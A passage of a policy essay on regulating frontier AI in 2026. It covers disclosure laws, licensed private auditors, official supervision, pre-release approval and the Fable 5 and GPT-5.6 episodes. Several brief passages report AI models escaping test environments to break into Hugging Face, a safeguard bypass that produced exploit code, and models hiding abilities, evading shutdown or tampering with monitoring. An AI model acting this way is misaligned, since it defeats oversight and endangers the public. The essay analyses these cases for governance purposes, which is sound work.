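SB 53 requires a developer to explain its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets it set them as high as it likes. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the ..." For example, a developer could decide that a model needs stronger safeguards only once it can design a new pathogen without help. If the developer accurately reports that its model cannot do this, it has complied, even if the model could guide a trained biologist through most of the work.

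Companies that promise the most also face the greatest risk of a penalty. OpenAI opened itself to the Midas Project's accusation by promising to assign four tiers to every model. If it had promised only to consider relevant risks before each release, it would have had no specific commitment to break. A careful lawyer who has read about that dispute will advise the next company to promise less. A company can also weaken its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

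Publishing safety plans helps discourage vagueness, because journalists, rivals and legislators can question a vague plan. But embarrassment puts limited pressure on developers, particularly if every large developer is equally vague. New York's law also requires a description "in detail", which might let the state's attorney general challenge an evasive plan.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed the problem more directly by having an official set minimum requirements for every plan. Such requirements can guarantee that a plan covers theft, internal use and loss of control, and that its thresholds are specific enough for an outsider to check, but not that the thresholds are set at the right level. Even the European Code lets each company define its own risk tiers, subject to the AI Office's view of whether they are adequate. In the three states, nobody is assigned to make that judgment.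 The auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, and a developer with a bad plan can do both.

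## Inspection by private auditors or public supervisors

Judging a developer's safety plan requires someone outside the company to see unpublished test results, security arrangements and internal systems, and to keep checking them as they change. A legislature can give this job to government-licensed private auditors or to officials with powers like those of bank examiners. Officials can usually order changes themselves, while auditors mostly have to persuade someone else to act.

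### Private auditors in the FRONTIER Act

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have had to retain an independent verification organization, or IVO, for continuing assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts their number at roughly five. Each would have chosen its own IVO, as King notes, but only from those licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have had to explain how they would test a developer's safeguards and keep their methods up to date. To license an applicant, the Under Secretary would have had to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

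The bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, gave an IVO access to the developer's unredacted documents, staff and systems. The IVO's work also covered models the developer used only internally. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO's report had to describe any material limit on its access. The IVO would have judged whether the developer's plan, management and safeguards were adequate, which auditors in Illinois do not have to do.

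At least every six months, the IVO would have sent a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have had 14 days to tell the IVO what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO another seven to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would also have had to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have had seven days to report this. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could have issued an emergency order.

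A developer that failed to retain an IVO, refused it access or missed a report would have faced the bill's usual penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the penalty clause covered procedure, and did not make it a violation to fail the assessment or to not make a recommended correction. Although the Under Secretary's regulations could have made some corrections mandatory, the clause set no penalty for refusing them. A developer might therefore have published a damning report and carried on, unless the danger was imminent. Few would have done so lightly, since an injured person could have used the report as evidence of negligence.

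*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the campaign group ARI, correctly objects that developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. The IVO would have given its own view of the risk, but the developer would not have needed a favourable report before release.

### The benefit-risk test

An IVO would have assessed whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

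A hypothetical model with expected benefits of $40 billion and a 0.5% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its expected harm is $25 billion. If a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected harm would fall to $5 billion and society would gain $19 billion, but the model would pass without it. The IVO's report had to recommend only the corrections necessary to reach an acceptable level, so it might never have mentioned this safeguard. A better test would also require every safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

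The bill did not specify whose benefits count. Since it referred to the benefits of the model, an IVO would probably have included gains to customers and the public as well as the developer's profits. On that reading, the test partly corrects the externality, because it counts strangers' losses. But it also lets gains to one group offset risks to another, so a model could pass because it saved office workers a lot of time, even if people living near chemical plants bore most of the risk and got nothing in return.

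The test counted harms more narrowly than benefits. Only catastrophic risk counted against a model, so a million separate frauds costing $5,000 each would not have counted, even though they total $5 billion. The baseline for benefits was also unclear. Suppose the invented model is worth $40 billion in total but only $3 billion more than a safer model already on sale. It passes if the IVO counts the whole $40 billion and fails if it counts only the improvement. The bill excluded risk from information that people could already find in public sources other than AI models, but it had no matching exclusion for benefits they could already get elsewhere.

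The probability of catastrophe is the hardest number to supply. The hypothetical model breaks even at 0.8%, so an IVO that estimated 0.5% would pass it and one that estimated 1% would fail it. Estimates by reviewers of Carlsmith's work differed by far more than that. A developer that can choose its IVO therefore has some control over the estimate, even if every IVO is honest.

### The case for private bodies

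Ball's June essay in Hyperdimensional gives practical reasons for using private auditors. They can pay well above government salaries and buy computing power quickly. He expects auditing to need new techniques, perhaps including AI systems that check a developer continuously, and doubts that government agencies would invent them. He also thinks foreign governments might accept a private body's findings more readily than an American agency's, which could reduce the regulatory burden on developers abroad.

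Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds a political argument against a single public regulator. He argues that every profession AI threatens would lobby it. Lawyers, for instance, might ask it to require that a licensed human review any legal work done by AI. Ball also expects Congress to underfund such an agency. He points to the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with outdated computers despite support from both parties.

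That earlier proposal let developers choose whether to join. To attract them, it would have protected those certified by a private body from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This protection would have removed much of a developer's incentive to prevent harm it could afford to pay for, even though the body that certified it might have been lenient. The FRONTIER Act avoided the need for such an incentive by making IVOs compulsory for the largest developers.

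An obvious objection is that private auditors would only check a developer against its own plan. Ball replies that developers are best placed to write the first plans, and that auditors working inside several companies would gradually learn how to improve them. This is a fair account of how standards might develop, but it gives little protection in the meantime. Ball is also connected to the idea's supporters as a former fellow at Fathom, which promotes IVOs and praised the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers improve their methods.

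Ball took the idea of competing regulators from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls the arrangement a regulatory market. Government sets the outcome it wants, for example that a model must not help terrorists develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators then compete to devise tests and rules to achieve it, and every developer must sign up with one of these regulators. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcome can lose its licence and therefore all its customers. Hadfield thinks this threat is credible because developers could move to a rival. The United States already has a private regulator for stockbrokers, FINRA, which works under a government agency but has no competitors.

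The scheme depends on government being able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. Government can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but it may have no catastrophes to count. If a rigorous regulator keeps a developer's risk at 0.1% a year and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the rigorous regulator and still 90% under the lenient one. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. They could get better evidence by studying near misses or having a second body repeat an assessment.

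### How much an auditor can vouch for

An audit's reliability is limited by the access the auditor had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers would know how far to rely on an audit. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
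| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, with limited internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Deeper tests, internal records and interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
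| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 and proposed it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if somebody invested in the necessary research soon.

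The levels matter because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the company. An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's best-known public model, for example, could have been accurate without mentioning the unreleased prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

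The FRONTIER Act gave IVOs access close to AAL-3, so Congress could have granted access that auditors did not yet know how to use fully. Money would not have been the main obstacle, since a $5 million annual audit would add at most about 0.15% to a top-tier developer's spending on AI development.

### Supervision by officials

Besides checking whether a company follows its own rules, bank examiners can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, look at a new product before customers get it, and require changes if they see a worrying pattern. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes similar powers over frontier developers.

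The law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting regular reports and sharing good practice among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Wills thinks this suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative, because officials can learn now and intervene later if necessary. Developers would also have a reason to be open with supervisors, since cooperation could earn them lighter treatment.

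Wills recognises that the same discretion can produce arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* summarises a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Because of these risks, the longer article would allow supervision only if supervision can achieve the objective, no other kind of regulation can, and the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

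Its conclusion is easier to accept for some powers than for others. Liability cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, and the state disclosure laws assign nobody to judge a plan, so some form of inspection seems necessary. But nobody has yet tried licensed private auditors on frontier developers, and that makes it hard to be sure that only officials with wide discretion could inspect them adequately. A legislature could apply the test to each power separately. Letting officials read test results poses little danger to anyone's freedom if they keep the results secure. Letting them delay a product on their own judgment poses much more danger, so the legislature should want stronger evidence that nothing milder would work.

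Koonin calls bank-examiner supervision a "genuinely thoughtful alternative" to requiring a model to pass safety tests before release. He thinks such tests are unlikely to work because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes quickly. An examiner who stays with a company can adapt to these changes better than a fixed test can. Even so, Koonin discusses the idea in a section on what the regulatory consensus gets wrong. He argues that national controls cannot bind foreign developers, and this limit applies to supervision too, though he accepts that domestic oversight can make a country's own developers more transparent and accountable.

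The comparison with banks is also limited within a single country, because AI supervisors have no agreed numerical minimum like the capital requirement that bank examiners check. They would rely more heavily on judgment than bank examiners do, at least at first.

### How inspectors fail

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An IVO would face a similar temptation. The FRONTIER Act partly addressed this problem for ordinary compliance auditors by forbidding any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depended on the result. It left the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

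A fixed fee does not fully protect an auditor's independence, as Brundage and colleagues point out, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An IVO that earned equal fees from the five largest developers, and had no other clients, would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay auditors instead, or a regulator could, using a levy on the industry, but they find little evidence on how well either would work.

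If the regulator also assigned the auditors, developers could not shop for a lenient one. But IVOs would then have less reason to compete on price and speed, and that competition is part of what Ball and Hadfield hope to gain from private bodies. The July bill would have struck a useful compromise by letting the developer choose its IVO while allowing the Under Secretary to order a further assessment at any time to check the findings. An IVO that expected another one to repeat its work would have had good reason not to judge its client too favorably.

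The threat of lawsuits would have put little pressure on IVOs, because the bill protected them from claims over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A small auditor could not have paid for a catastrophe anyway, and without this protection good firms might have stayed out of the market. But the protection made the risk of losing a licence even more important, and the Under Secretary might have hesitated to revoke one if few other IVOs were available.

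Officials do not depend on developers for fees, but a developer can still influence them. They may rely on its explanations because it understands the technology better, or hope to work for it later for much higher pay. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about regulators who defer too much and let a manufacturer certify its own work. Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, and may be harder, because one found to be captured could lose all its business. This threat is only effective if someone can detect the capture.

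The July bill would have improved the odds by sending the inspector's findings to several readers. State attorneys general could have opted to receive IVO reports, and the public would have seen redacted copies. A supervisor could share its findings with similar readers, but each additional recipient of an unredacted report would make developers' secrets less secure. Wills warns that access to those secrets may already make supervisors a target for hackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the most sensitive material only at the developer's offices, which would work equally well for officials.

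Private auditors and public supervisors draw on the same small group of experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI, many of them for governments. If five developers each needed a permanent inspection team of 30, the teams would employ 150 of these people. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the group further, because many experts own shares in developers or used to work for one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of frontier developers help with narrow technical questions.

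Private bodies can pay these experts more, but Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some to government. Ball concedes that the British and American government institutes have recruited able people. But he says staff at the American institute were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a June 2026 crisis over new models. A legislature that chose public supervisors would need to pay them properly and protect their work from such interruptions.

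Inspectors can also be too strict. An official who lets a dangerous model through will be blamed for it, but most of the people who lose from the delay of a safe one will never find out. Suppose an eight-week delay would avert $0.5 billion of expected harm but cost the developer and its customers $2 billion. The delay is not worth it, but an official who feels all of the harm and only a tenth of the cost will compare $0.5 billion with $0.2 billion and order it. This reverses the usual externality problem, because the official neglects costs to the developer and its customers rather than harm to the public.

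Ball argued in June that without a standard that made them comfortable, officials would answer "no" every time a developer asked to release a model. He proposed a safety standard, which officials could cite to defend an approval. A legislature could also require written reasons for any delay and make the delay expire on a set date unless the official renews it. Wills's approach of starting with informal guidance helps too, though an informal request from someone who can delay a release may feel much like an order.

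IVOs would have had their own reason to be too cautious. Under the July bill, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. It would therefore have been safest for an IVO to recommend every correction it could think of. The bill did not clearly require developers to make these corrections, so the important warnings might have been hard to find in long reports. Ranking the recommendations by how much risk each would remove would make such reports more useful.

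### Where inspection becomes control

The FRONTIER Act's inspection duties mostly had clear limits. A developer could know in advance whether it had to retain an IVO, what access it had to give and how large the penalties were. The benefit-risk test left much to the IVO's judgment, but an unfavourable judgment did not by itself stop a model.

Inspection would become more like detailed intervention if a developer needed a favourable report before every release or had to carry out every recommendation. The IVO would then be making some of the company's most important decisions, and being private would not narrow its discretion. Wills's supervisors would be closer to detailed intervention from the start, because they could delay a release on their own judgment.

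A legislature can instead give inspectors wide access but only a short list of possible orders. It might let a supervisor examine any internal system but delay a release only once, for at most 14 days, and only after identifying a specific catastrophic risk in writing. A developer could then plan for the longest possible delay, even if it could not predict which releases the supervisor would delay. But a supervisor who found a danger too complicated to resolve in 14 days would have to persuade a court or a more senior official to act before the delay ended.

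## Government approval before release and orders to stop a model

A supervisor who wants to delay a release has to find a reason and act on it. If the law requires approval, officials can keep a model off the market by doing nothing. This gives the state much more power than liability does, so anyone who defends an approval requirement has to explain why making developers pay for the harm they cause would not be enough.

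### An economic case for approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) presents a two-period model in which one developer has built an AI system and nobody yet knows how much it will harm people other than its users. In the first period, the developer can sell the system to everybody or test it by selling it to a limited group. In the second, the developer uses whatever the first period revealed about the harm to decide whether to sell the system to everybody or withdraw it.

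Suppose there are N households. Each user gains u, after allowing for any harm to themselves, and the developer can charge the whole of u as its price. Each extra user does an expected harm h to every household and to the developer. Then:

- The developer gains from a release if u > h.
- Everyone together gains only if u > (N + 1)h.

This is the usual externality, but the model also assumes that the developer thinks h is smaller than the rest of society does, and that officials cannot observe the developer's true belief.

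A test on μ people reveals the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed to make the test certain to reveal it, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the size of the test matters. The best test has κ·(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)) people, up to κ. If the two periods count equally, Λ is the expected gain per user from knowing the result in the second period, divided by the expected loss on each person in the test.

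Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 million households could each gain $100 per period from a system. There is a 70% chance that each user costs other people $20 and a 30% chance that the figure is $400. The expected cost is $134, so releasing the system immediately would lose an expected $34 per user. A test is still worthwhile, because if the cost turns out to be $20, society gains $80 per user in the second period. With α at 0.1 and κ at 100 million, a test on 1% of the population works 63% of the time, and the best test size is 13.5 million people. The developer is more optimistic than everyone else and puts the chance of the $400 cost at 5%.

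| Policy | Users in the first period | Expected net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 million | −$6.8 billion |
| Damages after harm occurs | 100 million | $2.2 billion |
| A charge in advance, based on the regulator's estimate | 18.9 million | $4.10 billion |
| Approval, with a limit on the size of the test | 13.5 million | $4.12 billion |

Damages work badly because the developer expects to pay only $39 per user, so it sells the system to everybody at once. If the harm turns out to be high, the developer will withdraw the system, but by then 100 million people will have used it.

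A charge of $134 in advance prevents the hasty release, since the developer pays the regulator's estimate instead of its own. But the developer still runs too large a test, because it is too confident that the result will let it sell to everyone. The regulator could correct this by charging optimistic developers more, but it would have to know what each developer believed, and every developer would pretend to be pessimistic. Charging all developers a single rate is a compromise, and generally not the ideal policy.

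Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first allows either a full release or a test with a limited number of people, then approves or withdraws the system based on the result. It never has to ask what the developer believes. British financial regulators have let firms try new products on small groups of customers since 2015, and governments that allow self-driving cars on certain roads also use a similar approach.

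In the invented example, approval is only about $27 million better than the charge in advance, a small gain for such a large power. The difference grows if the developer cannot pay. Guerreiro and colleagues represent limited liability by assuming that a developer never pays more than it earns from sales. A developer that earns $100 from each person in the test and pays at most $100 loses nothing by adding another, so it would test the system on everybody, and society's gain would fall back to $2.2 billion. A limit on the number of people in the test works regardless of the developer's wealth. Approval therefore has the greatest advantage over charges when the harm is too large for a company to pay for, which is also when liability fails.

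### What the argument takes for granted

The model measures success by society's beliefs about the harm, and the regulator shares those beliefs. If the true chance of the worse outcome were instead 10%, the average harm would be $58 per user, and immediate release to everyone would be right. A regulator that still believed the chance was 30% would limit the system to a small test and, if the test revealed nothing, refuse approval. This would cost society about $4.9 billion compared with damages, more than twice what approval gained when the regulator was right. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society, which is plausible for companies in a race but rules out the case where approval does the most damage.

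Another important assumption is that the developer can reverse a release and that a withdrawn system does no harm in the second period. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but it cannot take back a weapon design or a stolen database that the model has already helped somebody obtain. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. Selling such a model to a limited group is hardly a test, because any member might pass it on. The developer would have to do its testing before anyone else received the weights.

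A test must also be able to reveal the danger. If a system causes a disaster once in a billion uses, a test of 13.5 million uses would reveal this only about 1% of the time, and the first sign might be the disaster itself. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for weaknesses, as testing, and it suits rare dangers much better. But they did not design their formula for harms that even a small test can cause, such as when an agent escapes from its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they reached Hugging Face.

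Guerreiro and colleagues' model has only one developer, and officials may learn less from each developer when there are several. They cite work by Callander and Li, who find that when firms understand a technology better than the regulator does, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information, so it approves fewer good products. Guerreiro and colleagues also acknowledge that dominant firms may shape the rules to suit themselves, that compliance could stifle innovation, and that the policy would need large public spending on computing power and experts.

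### Whether delay teaches anything

Economists disagree about whether caution should mean using less AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns about its risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 model, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, uncertainty about possible disasters resolves over time, so society has a reason to adopt the technology later. Gans argued in 2024 that people learn about AI's harms by using it, which may justify faster adoption if society can reverse that adoption.

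In the invented example, the best choice depends on whether researchers would discover the harm during the first period without anybody using the system. If they would, society should wait, because it would avoid the cost of a test and expect to gain $5.6 billion. If only use can reveal the harm, waiting produces nothing, and the test is worth $4.12 billion.

People probably learn about the risks of frontier AI both before a model is released and from its use afterward. Given more time before release, researchers can develop better tests and hospitals can repair their software. But once a model is in use, outsiders often find weaknesses that the developer missed. An approval system should therefore specify what officials expect to learn during a delay. A month's delay can be worthwhile if it is spent testing the model, but nobody learns anything if the model is just waiting in a queue because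 the agency has too few staff.

### The June order and the recall of Fable

In the spring of 2026, some American officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ruled this out. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

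The order instead gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well models can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

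Many accounts wrongly describe this as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor sets a date by which everyone else must get the model. A developer and the government could in principle agree to limit it to the partners indefinitely.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access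 to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did mention a general fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the company's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he required Anthropic to apply for a licence "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

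Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says weaker models already on sale could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If so, recalling Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used those models instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but other researchers could check it by giving the same tasks to the models it names.

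The government had some reason to worry even if this bypass was minor. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. When officials learned that somebody had got past those safeguards, they could not immediately know what else the method would let people do. This is a good argument for a short pause to find out, but a weaker one for an indefinite ban.

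On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" in its work with Anthropic and noted the company's promise to cooperate on standards and releases. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Customers had had access to Fable for three days before losing it for 19 days.

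During those days, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The recall also took Mythos away from people who were using it to protect computers, so a recall can reduce safety as well as profits.

### Export law as a power to recall

The Commerce Department used a type of notice that lets it confidentially inform a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law applies. The regulation cited in the notice concerns military intelligence in certain countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals everywhere. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's parameters or source code, and the department has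 generally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that a foreign company with enough of the model's answers can use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the rules already exclude compiled software from the relevant category, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

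On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

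The company Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so courts had little time to settle these questions. An order can do most of its commercial damage before a judge rules, so a right to sue protects a developer much less if the case moves at the usual speed.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was still unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve early customers case by case, and that it thought a staggered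 release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments had access.

OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company argues that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

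The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI met with senior officials. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly two days later. The broad release on 9 July, confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), ended a 13-day preview. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary.

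Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the government had given OpenAI clearance, but a White House official denied it, saying "no such permission is required or granted". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The White House was right that OpenAI didn't legally need permission to release GPT-5.6 in June, but the company had just seen the government take a rival's best model off the market.

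The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the 1 August deadline. Officials presented it to about a dozen companies on 4 August but declined to publish it. The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified, but its tests and threshold for coverage are classified. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" in it.

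Three days after the meeting, Protect Democracy, an organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the full text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). By 1 September it was pursuing the records in court (Protect Democracy, court filing, 2026). The government was still refusing to release them two months later, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

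### Critics on the left and right

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to how the government acted. The paper argues that the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, which made the voluntary scheme voluntary in name only. It warns that without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own.

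These examples are hypothetical, but the administration's history with Anthropic makes the general worry reasonable. In February, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Allies of the administration denied that the dispute influenced the June controls. If the government had published criteria, officials could have supported that denial by showing that Fable had failed a test every model had to pass.

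The Brennan Center, which also criticises the administration from the left, doubts that the government has the staff for the job. The agency responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure from hackers has lost a third of its workforce and nearly all its senior career officials. The order also leaves open what happens if testing is incomplete when the 30 days end, or if officials and the developer disagree about a fix.

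Critics on the right objected mainly to the delay. An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review, and Trump rejected it because he thought it might stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, dropped his opposition when the period fell to 30 days. Ball objected to the lack of any known standard for getting permission. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September, groups from both left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework.

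Secrecy may also favour large companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft that most of their competitors never saw, and smaller laboratories complained about this in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry thought excluded firms might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Just Security suggests that leading companies may prefer to deal with officials privately because they expect to have influence. But the two companies that the government restricted, OpenAI and Anthropic, have not behaved that way. OpenAI opposed making the process permanent, and Anthropic wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

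### Approval by request and under published criteria

The launch of GPT-5.6 only partly resembled the two-stage policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. A small group used the model and officials studied it before the general release. Under their policy, however, the regulator has the power to set the limit and bases its second decision on the test result. US officials asked for a limit on GPT-5.6, and nobody outside the talks knows which result persuaded them to drop it, so the next developer cannot tell from that launch what its own model has to achieve.

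If the government approved models under published criteria, a developer would know whether the law covers its model, what it must show about the model, when officials must answer, and where it can appeal. The 2026 practice doesn't reliably provide any of this. The coverage threshold is secret, and the 30-day limit applies only to access that developers give voluntarily, so it doesn't prevent officials from asking for more time or using another law.

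Developers have no way to appeal because the government promised not to require licences. It claims that it does not grant permission, so it never officially refuses permission either. OpenAI therefore had no decision to challenge in June, and officials had no duty to explain themselves. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A licensing law would have given the state more legal power, but OpenAI would probably have known more about how officials could use that power.

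Some secrecy is justified. A regulator may need to hide its test questions, as schools do, and published hacking tests could show attackers which weaknesses most worry the authorities. But neither reason justifies keeping the procedure or the timetable secret.

Approval by request has one practical advantage, speed. Fable returned in 19 days and GPT-5.6 needed 13, while the medical devices described earlier often waited many months for a decision under published rules. Officials and engineers who solve a problem together may finish sooner than an agency that must write down its reasons and treat everyone the same. A statute could preserve some of this speed by treating a model as approved if officials do not object within a fixed time, although an understaffed agency might then let through a dangerous model. Two cases in one summer are also too few to show how quickly officials would work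 if ten companies released models in the same month.

### Emergency orders with limits

A legislature can let developers release models without prior approval but give the government the power to stop a model in an emergency. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the same month, would have done so too, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

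| | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Grounds | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Hiding abilities, evading shutdown or loss of control; conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
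| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Generally those developed with at least $100 million of computing power, by companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue |
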